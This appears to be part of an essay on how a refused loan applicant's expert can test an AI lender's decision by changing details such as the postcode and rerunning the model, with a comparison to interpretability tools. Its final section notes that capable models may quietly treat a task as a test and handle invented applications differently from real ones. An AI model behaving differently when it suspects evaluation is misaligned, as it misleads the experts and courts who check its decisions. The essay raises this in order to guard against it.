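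*Who Put the I in AI* (2026), a philosophy paper, sets a strict condition for treating a model's account of itself as evidence. Researchers would have to independently identify the internal state that the account describes, then change that state while keeping the prompt the same. If the account did not change to match, it would not be evidence of the state. This is a good test of whether a model can report on itself, but a refused applicant can ask the easier question of whether the stated reasons were complete. Her expert can change her postcode and rerun the model. If the refusal becomes an approval and the stated reasons never mentioned the postcode, they left out something decisive.

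### Why rerunning the decision is usually better

Testing the decision directly would serve most litigants better than looking inside the model. It requires the right to run the model but not to see its weights or activations, so it threatens trade secrets less. It also measures the effect on the decision, which is what an applicant wants to prove.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse an application on one run and approve the same application on the next. An expert should run each version of the application many times. Suppose a lender's model refuses an application in 90 of 100 runs with the applicant's own northern postcode, and in 30 of 100 with a southern one. The difference is 60 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 49 to 71.

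Even if the original file would also have been refused in all 30 runs where the altered file was refused, the other 60 of its 90 refusals depended on the postcode. So the chance that the postcode made the difference to her own refusal is at least 60 in 90, or about two-thirds. Justice Brennan used similar arithmetic in *McCleskey*.

The expert can test rival explanations in the same way. If changing only the branch still leads to 89 refusals in 100, the branch is not a plausible alternative explanation. A jury can follow this without learning what a transcoder or an activation is, and the lender can repeat the experiment overnight.

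Interpretability has an advantage when nobody knows which part of an application to change. A long application contains thousands of words, and an unusual phrase might have caused the refusal. A graph or a generated text could suggest a few candidates for the expert to test. A tool that is right 31 percent of the time is quite useful for this purpose, because a false lead only requires another set of runs.

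Neither approach works if the company has deleted the model, and neither can prove what the lender's managers intended.

Direct testing also has a weakness specific to capable language models. If they can treat a task as a test without mentioning it, they might handle an expert's invented applications differently from real ones. The evidence so far comes from safety and programming tests, so the size of this risk in lending is unknown. An expert can reduce it by making one realistic change to the applicant's real file and sending it through the lender's ordinary system with the same standing instructions. If the model refuses the unaltered file noticeably more or less often than expected from the lender's records, something about the test has changed the model's behaviour, and the expert should find out what before testifying.
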